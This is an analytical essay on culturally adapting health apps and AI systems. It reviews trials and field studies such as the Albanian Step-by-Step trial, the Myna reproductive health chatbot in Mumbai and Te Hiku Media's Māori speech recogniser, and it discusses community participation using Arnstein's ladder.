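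The participants were Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany. Both groups got the programme in Albanian. For the surface version, the team translated the programme and revised its text and pictures after potential users commented on them.

The deep version drew on earlier interviews in which Albanian-speaking immigrants described suffering as given by God or fate and something people must endure. The team added Albanian expressions for distress and an exercise on the causes of suffering, which explained the treatment in terms of those beliefs. In another new exercise, the team asked users how their recovery could benefit their family or community. The team put most of the changes in the introduction, hoping they would persuade more people to continue.

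The researchers needed 320 people to complete the opening questionnaires. They recruited for more than a year through social media, doctors, mosques, associations and television, but of the 222 people they included, only 97 completed the questionnaires. They ended the trial early when funding ran out.

| Stage | Surface version | Deep version |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the trial | 112 | 110 |
| Completed the opening questionnaires | 47 | 50 |
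| Finished the introduction | 24 | 23 |
| Finished the third session | 5 | 6 |
| Finished all five sessions | 4 | 5 |
| Completed the six-week assessment | 9 | 9 |
| Completed the follow-up three months later | 7 | 4 |

The numbers in the table are far too small to show that deep adaptation makes no difference. About 4.5% of the surface group and 5.5% of the deep group finished the third session. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 percentage points in favour of the surface version to 7 in favour of the deep one, so the deep version could have more than doubled the completion rate or reduced it almost to zero.

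The trial provides even less evidence about depression. Only 18 people completed the six-week assessment, nine in each group, and the researchers rightly didn't analyse their symptoms. A trial with groups that small has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is much larger than any plausible benefit of adaptation. The 18 were also probably unusually motivated, since the other 92% of participants had dropped out.

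More than half of the participants left during the opening questionnaires, before they saw any of the adapted content, so neither version could have affected whether they stayed. The 97 who got further allow a slightly better comparison, in which 24 of 47 finished the surface introduction and 23 of 50 finished the deep one. The new exercises showed no sign of keeping people in the programme, although the deep introduction was also more demanding.

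### Why so few people used the app

Step-by-Step had kept many more of its users in Lebanon, where 65% of Lebanese participants and 46% of Syrian refugees dropped out. Trained helpers in Lebanon contacted participants every week, while the helpers in the Albanian trial only answered questions. That difference in support alone might explain much of the gap in dropout.

To look for other reasons, Heim, Ademi and colleagues interviewed 17 Albanian speakers in Switzerland, aged 19 to 59 (*Why Did Our Trial Not Work Out?*, 2024). The interviewees looked at the advertisements and went through the deep version's introduction. They hadn't taken part in the trial, and some were acquaintances of the interviewers, so their answers can only suggest why others left.

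Many of the problems interviewees raised had little to do with beliefs about illness. The advertisements looked unfinished and didn't make clear what the app was, and some people thought it was a way to message a psychologist. Interviewees also worried about their data. In nine of the 11 interviews, someone had trouble understanding the instructions or finding their way around. Most thought the programme would be good for the community, but they all said they wouldn't use it themselves, and one said people wouldn't want others to associate them with "crazy" people.

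The interviews also show that "Albanian-speaking" is a limited proxy for culture. Younger people wanted the option of French or German, while older people saw little use in an app for distress. About a quarter of the trial participants who gave their background were born in Switzerland or Germany, and two-thirds were 30 or younger. An introduction about fate and endurance may have suited their parents better. People also disagreed about the app's use of standard Albanian, because Albanian speakers use two main dialects.

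Several older interviewees said the character's story made them feel "exchangeable". One objected to hearing how common the problem was, because it made them "one of the two billion" whom nobody would look after. The team had chosen the story and expressions carefully, but these interviewees still felt the programme wasn't about them.

### Trials and field studies of AI

We found no trial of an AI system from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the effect of cultural or language adaptation, though one may exist. The closest studies either lack a comparison group or vary something other than culture.

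One system with fairly deep cultural adaptation is a reading companion for bilingual Latino families in the United States. In *Rosita Reads With My Family*, Xu, He and colleagues (2023) built a voice agent around Rosita, a Sesame Street character from Mexico, and put it in an e-book. In the story, Rosita's grandmother visits from Mexico and shows her how to make guacamole and salsa. After each page, the agent asks the child about the story and then suggests a question for the family, such as which foods they make together. It accepts answers in English, Spanish or a mixture. The software matches each answer to categories the researchers prepared, so it is much more limited than a current chatbot.

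In *A Home Study of Parent-Child Co-Reading with a Bilingual Conversational Agent*, He, Levine and colleagues (2024) gave five families a tablet with two such books for a week, after a first test with 18 pairs of parents and children. The families read together about eight times on average. The children's average score on questions about words from the books rose from 39% to 55%, and every child improved. The family questions prompted nearly five turns of talk each between parent and child, compared with about one and a half between child and agent.

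The study shows that families will use such a system at home, but it can't show that the cultural design helped, because there was no comparison group. The children might have learned as much from any book with those words in it, or done better because they had seen the questions before. The grandmother's recipes, the two languages and the family questions were also tested together. A version with the same questions but a different story could show whether the recipes mattered. One parent liked the idea but wanted content that was "not just Mexican".

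There is even less evidence about mental health chatbots in Africa. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviewed 52 studies from 2017 to 2025, only one of which took place in Africa. About a quarter of the studies explicitly adapted a chatbot to a culture. Most of the chatbots worked only in English, and few used large language models.

In their review, Lebese and Tsibolane call cultural adaptation "a prerequisite for effectiveness". They cite examples such as a Thai chatbot for older people that drew on Buddhist principles and won users' trust. But the review doesn't pool outcomes or separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of having a chatbot at all. Its framework for African chatbots is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it in a trial. The Ubuntu-guided therapy model, one attempt to build such a system, was evaluated without real users.

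Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with supportive instructions, GPT-4 without them, or a waiting list. The instructions told the model to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma. The researchers concluded that the instructions, not the model alone, were critical to the benefit. The instructions were not cultural, but the same design could test whether cultural instructions improve outcomes. According to a companion paper, *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), the women had a single one-hour session in English, and the researchers left local languages and expressions for later work.

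Larger trials can also lack an untailored message for comparison. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), 915 American adults who had never had bowel cancer screening got a message that AI had tailored to their demographic group, a conversation with a chatbot, standard leaflets or nothing. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points, compared with 7.5 for the leaflets. Because no group got an untailored AI message, the trial can't show how much the tailoring contributed, if anything. It also didn't measure how many people were later screened.

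### Good test scores without better diets

A nutrition trial, although it didn't involve culture, gives a reason to doubt that high ratings for an adapted system will lead to better outcomes. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) started with a chatbot that used fixed templates to comment on people's food diaries, and added two features based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. One reworded the templates to make them more varied, and the other offered supportive advice about problems such as eating under stress.

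Both features had done well in earlier tests. Twenty people compared the reworded messages with the originals, and about 65% of their responses favoured the new wording. The researchers had trained the advice model on replies checked by experts, and it scored well on automatic measures of text quality.

In the trial, 81 people used the original chatbot, the reworded version or the version with both features for seven weeks. The researchers compared the three groups on diet, mood and use of the chatbot. Only two of the 33 statistical comparisons were significant, about as many as one would expect by chance. People with both features used the chatbot on more days than those with the original, but their version also prompted them every Friday to ask for advice.

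With fewer than 30 people per group, the trial could have missed a modest improvement, and a newer model might have given better advice. But the result shows that a preference for certain wording can be a poor guide to what people will eat. The ratings that immigrants and refugees gave to AI-adapted therapy texts have the same limitation. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a 45-person trial of mindfulness chatbots, similarly found that the versions differed more in how much people used them than in how people said they felt.

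### A trial that would settle the matter

*An Online Mindfulness Intervention for International Students* calls for "dismantling trials", which compare an adapted programme with the unadapted one to find out what the adaptation adds. A network of clinics in Ankara could run one with a diabetes chatbot, giving all patients the same model, reminders and choice of languages, and varying only the adaptation.

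| Version | What the patient gets |
|---|---|
| Standard | The clinics' existing advice, well translated |
| Surface | The same advice with local names, greetings, pictures and dishes |
| Group default | Advice that assumes the habits most common in the patient's community, such as one relative cooking for everyone |
| Individual | Questions about who cooks, what the patient eats and whether they fast, followed by advice based on the answers |

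The main outcome would be average blood sugar after six months, which the clinics could take from routine blood tests. Researchers would then have results even for patients who stopped using the chatbot, avoiding the worst problem of the Albanian trial. They should count these patients in the group they were assigned to. They should also assign everyone in a household to the same group, since relatives may share a phone, and use the same version of the model throughout.

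Researchers would also record how often patients used the chatbot and how much they liked it. To measure calibrated trust, they could show patients sample answers at the end of the trial, some of them wrong, and ask which ones the patients would follow. The researchers would then need to correct the wrong answers.

To measure perceived stereotyping, they could turn the complaint about feeling "exchangeable" into statements that patients rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

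- The chatbot assumed things about me because of my background.
- It would have given the same advice to anyone from my community.
- When I said that something didn't apply to me, it changed its advice.

The team would first have to test these statements in each language, with people who fit the local norm and people who don't. Ratings alone would miss assumptions that patients didn't notice, so reviewers who don't know which version a patient used could read a sample of conversations and count the chatbot's claims about the patient that the patient never made. They could also check whether the chatbot dropped a claim after the patient corrected it.

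Before assigning patients to trial arms, researchers should ask all of them about the habits that the cultural default assumes. Suppose the default improves blood sugar by 0.3 standard deviations for the 80% of patients it fits and worsens it by 0.4 for the other 20%. The average improvement would be 0.16, so the trial would look like a modest success. To detect the harm reliably, researchers would need to recruit extra patients whose households don't follow the assumed habits.

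Such a trial would have to be large. A 90% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups requires about 21/*d*² people per group, which is about 78 for an effect of 0.52 and about 526 for an effect of 0.2. To detect the smaller effect with four versions, and with blood tests missing for a fifth of patients, the clinics would have to enrol about 2,630 people. To show that two versions work equally well, they would also have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

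Testing four versions would distinguish failures that a simple comparison with the standard chatbot would not. If patients preferred the surface version but their blood sugar was no better than with the standard one, the local names and dishes would have been tokenism in practice. If the group default helped most patients but scored badly on stereotyping among the rest, the clinics would know which patients it was failing. The individual version could avoid both problems, unless patients grew tired of its questions and stopped using it.

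## Interviews, co-design and community-run systems

A trial can show that patients felt stereotyped, but not which sentence made them feel that way or who could have changed it. Researchers can find out by interviewing users or by designing a system with them, which is called co-design. This work usually involves too few people to show how common a complaint is, but developers can learn from it what to fix.

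What users say in focus groups can contradict the ratings they give. *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* (Deva, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), whose title means roughly "Does family planning happen after marriage?", describes a reproductive health chatbot in Mumbai. The women who tested it consistently rated its answers highly and never used the space for comments. In focus groups, however, they were frustrated that it sent them to a doctor without telling them enough. They were using it because they had nobody else to ask. The charity that built the chatbot was paying them to test it, which may have discouraged low ratings.

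### The ladder of participation

A complaint changes a system only if someone with the power to change it listens. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government's Model Cities programme on citizen participation, ranked ways of involving the public by how much power they give the public. Her ladder has eight rungs, shown here from the top.

| Rung | What the public can do | Arnstein's category |
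|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the votes | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions that officials may ignore | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials have planned | Tokenism |
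| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to "cure" them | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan | Non-participation |

Surveys are a common form of consultation, and Arnstein explained how they can mislead. Poor mothers kept telling surveyors they wanted small playgrounds. Most didn't know what else was on offer, so they asked for something small they might actually get. If they had known free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower.

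Consultation can still improve a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed lessons in how to shop because local stores overcharged them. Residents explained that the stores also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to replace the lessons with new credit services. A low rung therefore shows that nobody was obliged to take people's advice, but the advice may still have had an effect.

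Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification. The public and officials are each divided among themselves, and an organisation can hire local people at any rung, for their skills or to keep them quiet. For an AI system, it helps to ask separately who chose the problem, the data and the tests, and who decided whether to release it.

### What people notice in pictures of their own culture

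Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, applied thick description to testing image generators. The researchers, who work at Google, recruited 15 people in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts based on their own lives, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They first commented on the resulting images individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. The participants' comments fell into five groups.

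| What participants judged | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The generator couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower accurately |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka had no beaches, post offices or railway stations |
| Specificity | Saris looked northern Indian instead of Marathi |
| Coherence | A Sinhalese New Year scene had Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns |
| Connotation | All the men in pictures of Pakistan had beards |

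Only the first of these has a simple right answer. The complaint about beards is especially hard to score because many Pakistani men have beards, so each picture could be accurate. The stereotype is visible only across the whole set, so a test that grades one image at a time would miss it.

Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. In Pakistan, one person argued that women in traditional clothes represented the culture better than a small minority in Western ones. Another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". A third said that ambassadors would want flattering pictures but ordinary people wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in. A Kashmiri woman pointed out that adding women in hijabs might count as diversity elsewhere but in Kashmir just showed the majority again.

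A developer could turn some of these comments into a checklist, but not all, because participants sometimes could say only that an image had the wrong "vibe". The study leaves open how such comments should change a model. It was a consultation, since participants chose the prompts and the standards but had no say over the generator itself.

### Cultural redlines

van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, asked a much larger group what AI shouldn't depict at all. They surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. One question was whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should "NEVER" appear in generative AI, a limit the researchers call a cultural redline.

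The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. Between 21% and 36% weren't sure. No country had a majority for redlines, and more people said yes than no only in Cameroon, Italy, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. These figures don't support the researchers' description of a "significant global consensus".

Those who said yes often mentioned religion, including prayers and sacred objects. The researchers propose two tiers of protection. A model would refuse to produce sacred rituals, specific prayers and images of the divine that people said should never appear. It would depict other religious objects only when it could do so very accurately. Regional settings would make refusals more or less likely depending on the user's location.

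One answer shows the danger of setting rules by region. The researchers quote "Pyramids and Egyptian monuments" as a redline from the Emirates, though it probably came from an Egyptian living there. They then cite "monuments" as a sensitive subject in the Emirates. A filter built this way could refuse to draw the pyramids for people in Dubai and still draw them for people in Cairo. The example quoted from India is a complaint about stereotypical pictures of the country, which calls for better pictures rather than a ban.

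Like the survey about playgrounds, this one is weakened by a question that didn't mention what people would lose under a ban. Someone who wants AI kept away from prayers may still want a child to get its help with homework about a religious festival.

van Liemt and colleagues also propose giving communities a larger role. Local people would rate a model's answers, community leaders would choose test material, and communities would help audit models after release. These steps would improve on a survey, but none gives a community the right to stop a release. The researchers themselves warn that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes.

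### A reproductive health chatbot in Mumbai

Deva and colleagues studied a chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity in Mumbai, built with help from women from a poor migrant neighbourhood. Myna paid the women to write questions, which it planned to use for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did badly, so Myna switched to GPT-4 and had it look up answers in a collection of medical documents. The women then tested the chatbot, and health professionals checked its replies.

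Most users wrote in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English in Roman letters. The system translated each question into English, found relevant documents and told GPT-4 to answer as an experienced Indian gynaecologist. It then translated the answer into Hinglish and replaced medical terms with local ones from a dictionary that Myna kept updating.

Some of the cultural changes were on the surface. Myna added "Namaste" as a greeting, and a doctor on the team had the chatbot address users with the formal *aap* instead of the informal *tu*. The 2,118 questions that women asked between December 2023 and March 2024 revealed problems that politeness couldn't fix:

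- A woman asked why she couldn't get pregnant, using a phrase that literally asks why a baby doesn't stop. The chatbot took it to mean that her baby wouldn't stop crying.
- Another asked whether condoms cause HIV. The chatbot began its answer with "Yes" and went on to explain that condoms protect against it.
- A newly married woman said her family was pressing her to have a baby she didn't want yet. The chatbot listed contraceptives and ignored the family.

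When the women complained about being sent to a doctor, Myna added the option of a remote consultation, so their advice had some effect. But Myna chose the subject, ran the tests and controlled the release.

### When sensitivity and frankness conflict

Polite wording can remove information. When the chatbot explained that a contraceptive sponge "is put" in the vagina, the same doctor thought the verb was too explicit and preferred one meaning "use". The second verb is more discreet, but a woman who has never seen a sponge needs to know where it goes.

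The same problem came up when Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested a later version of the chatbot on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI built with doctors. In one, the user's period was almost two weeks late. The chatbot suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", which avoids implying that an unmarried woman has had sex. The answer received no credit on HealthBench because it didn't clearly recommend a test for anyone sexually active. Dey and colleagues consider the two phrasings equivalent, but they may not be for every user. One woman in the earlier study said she had just married and didn't know how to have sex, so she might not know whether there was a chance she was pregnant.

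Users who speak indirectly may still want direct answers. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual health chatbot, participants said "after marriage" when they meant pregnancy. But they valued the chatbot's privacy, and one praised its direct answers for countering family myths. A system can understand euphemisms without using them, as it can with dialects.

Others want more caution. Participants in *Socheton* (2025), a study of an AI tool for reproductive well-being, found some modern language on the subject unacceptable, sometimes even in private. One group was disappointed when a health worker recommended menstrual cups instead of homemade cloth pads. The group thought cups were good products, but only if the family accepted them.

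*Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* ("There are no questions", 2025) describes a maternal health chatbot that women often reached through relatives or only when they could get hold of a phone. The paper recommends designing for decisions that families make together and treating silence as a form of engagement. Designing for joint decisions would suit some women but could expose those who use a chatbot to avoid asking their families. Asking each woman privately who else reads her messages would be safer than assuming that she shares the chatbot or uses it alone.

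### When low scores hide good answers

The HealthBench test also shows what local reviewers can add to a score. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 questions, and its scores were consistently low. Two Hindi-speaking reviewers then read the answers and found that several had lost marks for fitting India:

- Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended Indian fish such as rohu and katla. The scoring guide wanted a list drawn from American shops.
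- Asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it said that government hospitals fit one free. The guide wanted American insurance rules and prices in dollars.
- Asked about breastfeeding in public, it described Indian law and suggested using a shawl for privacy. The guide wanted American law and a comparison of countries.

The reviewers weren't independent, because they co-authored the study and carried it out with Myna. One of their defences is also less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier said that she cried every day, couldn't sleep and wanted medicine. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The reviewers reasonably objected that the guide called for the names of prescription drugs. But home remedies, even familiar ones, are a poor answer to possible postnatal depression, and the woman had said she didn't know whether she could see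 a doctor. An independent reviewer might have agreed with the low score.

The scores and reviews cannot show whether women's health improves. The Gates Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of an AI-Powered Chatbot for Heavy Menstrual Bleeding* describes a planned randomised trial with 400 women in Mumbai.

### An Ubuntu counselling framework, item by item

*An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* changes the content of advice more than Myna does, but without feedback from users. The South African team adapted cognitive behavioural therapy using Ubuntu, an African philosophy that stresses people's ties to one another, and fine-tuned a model on the adapted dialogues.

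| Change | Depth | What users might object to |
|---|---|---|
| Titles such as "Mama" and "Tata" | Surface | The title may be too familiar or come from another language |
| Greeting people with "Sawubona" | Surface | It is a Zulu greeting, and many South Africans speak other languages |
| Simpler language | Surface | It may sound condescending |
| References to the Bible or ancestors | Surface if only the wording changes, deep if the advice does | Some people are secular, and some Christians reject ancestral rites |
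| Ubuntu version of behavioural activation, which encourages rewarding activities | Deep | Activities with family may be harmful if the family is the problem |
| Ubuntu version of cognitive restructuring, which questions unhelpful thoughts | Deep | A person may need to put their own needs before the group's |

New metaphors would also be a surface change if the advice stayed the same. The two reworked therapy techniques carry a greater risk of stereotyping because users are less likely to notice an assumption about African families than a wrong greeting.

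Clinical psychologists reviewed the system, and the team evaluated it with case studies and an automatic measure of conversation quality. No users have tested it in live conversation. Although psychologists can catch unsafe advice, they can't tell whether a student in Soweto would find "Mama" warm or ridiculous.

### Institutions and the move past pilots

A system may reach few people even if its users like it. Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight free, non-profit AI projects in seven countries. They interviewed ten AI developers and seven experts in fields such as health and farming. The largest project sends about 1.1 million text messages a month to women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, while the smallest, which advises on livestock in India, has fewer than 500 users.

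They found that a system needed the backing of an organisation with authority in its field to move beyond a pilot. They also found that people's work mattered more than technical skill. Staff had to collect local material, adapt the system and check its output, and developers needed constant help from experts in the field.

This is useful evidence about how projects survive, but it comes from insiders. The researchers chose only projects already in use, so they couldn't compare them with failed pilots, and they didn't interview users. Two of the researchers had helped develop three of the systems, although they interviewed other people from those teams. If institutions do decide which projects survive, users gain real power only when they have a say in those institutions.

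### Te Hiku Media and community control

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of an institution owned by its users' communities. It belongs to five Māori tribes, or *iwi*. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted a quick way to transcribe them. In 2018, it asked people to read sentences aloud, and by its own account about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used these recordings to build a speech recogniser. By 2024, it reported accuracy of about 92% for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixed the language with English.

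Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and their use should benefit Māori. When an American company offered to pay for recordings, Te Hiku refused because it worried that others would use the data to build products and sell the language back to its speakers.

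The community's institution therefore chose the problem, collected the data, tested the system and decided who could use it, which puts the project at the top of Arnstein's ladder. But the institution can't control recordings that are already public. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on more than 1,000 hours of web audio that it labelled as Māori, and members of Te Hiku's team objected that nobody had asked their people.

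The five tribes with control are only some of the Māori tribes. Te reo has regional dialects, and speakers elsewhere might make different choices about their recordings. Tribal control also doesn't prove that the recogniser works well for everyone. To show that, Te Hiku would need accuracy figures for different dialects and for both new learners and fluent elders.

### Where the projects stand

| Project | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the data | Who set or ran the tests | Who controls release or use | Highest rung for the people affected |
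|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick evaluations | Google researchers | Participants wrote the prompts | Participants set the standards | The developer | Consultation |
| Redlines survey | Google researchers | Survey respondents | Researchers | Developers | Consultation |
| Myna chatbot | Myna | Local women wrote questions, and Myna prepared documents | Local women and health professionals | Myna | Consultation, with some changes |
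| Ubuntu framework | University researchers | The research team | Researchers and psychologists | The research team | None for users so far |
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku | Māori speakers | Te Hiku | Te Hiku | Citizen control |

The rung assignments are judgements based on Arnstein's definitions. The rungs measure how much power participants have, not how good the resulting system is, so a hospital that consults patients could produce a better chatbot than a community that runs its own.

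### Who speaks for a community

Participants rarely represent everyone a system will serve. The 18 women whose details Deva and colleagues list all had at least a tenth-grade education. All were also married, though unmarried women face the strongest taboo against asking about contraception. Even people from the same country can know little about one another. In the Pakistan workshop, one participant described egg-breaking contests at Nauroz, a spring festival, and another described music and sports. A third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

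The people a workshop misses matter less when the aim is to find problems than when it is to measure how common they are. If one participant explains why a picture is insulting, that is enough reason to investigate. A survey that includes people the workshop missed can then show how many others agree.

Community leaders create a different problem because they have power of their own. Myna's chatbot told a user that Islam permits vasectomy and female sterilisation, although many Muslim scholars object to permanent methods. A religious adviser could have caught the mistake, but one opposed to all contraception could also have removed the rest of the answer. The chatbot sometimes tells users to consult a religious leader as well as a doctor, which may be bad advice for a woman hiding contraceptive pills from her in-laws.

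Developers can reduce this risk by asking leaders to check what their faith teaches without letting them decide what medical information others receive. They can also reserve places for women, young people and religious minorities, and let these groups meet separately. Even then, someone has to settle disagreements, and the ladder doesn't cover how a community should do so fairly.

Small projects also depend on companies that local people can't influence. Six of the eight projects that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied use large language models. Myna built its chatbot on OpenAI's models, so a change in how a model handles sexual topics could undo months of work. Te Hiku trained its own recogniser, but used software and chips from the American company Nvidia.

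A local group can still keep control of the parts it makes. Myna's dictionary, medical documents and bank of women's questions would work with another company's model. If the women also had the right to rerun their questions after every update and block any version that did worse, they would have real power over the system instead of just being consulted, even though they couldn't change the underlying model.
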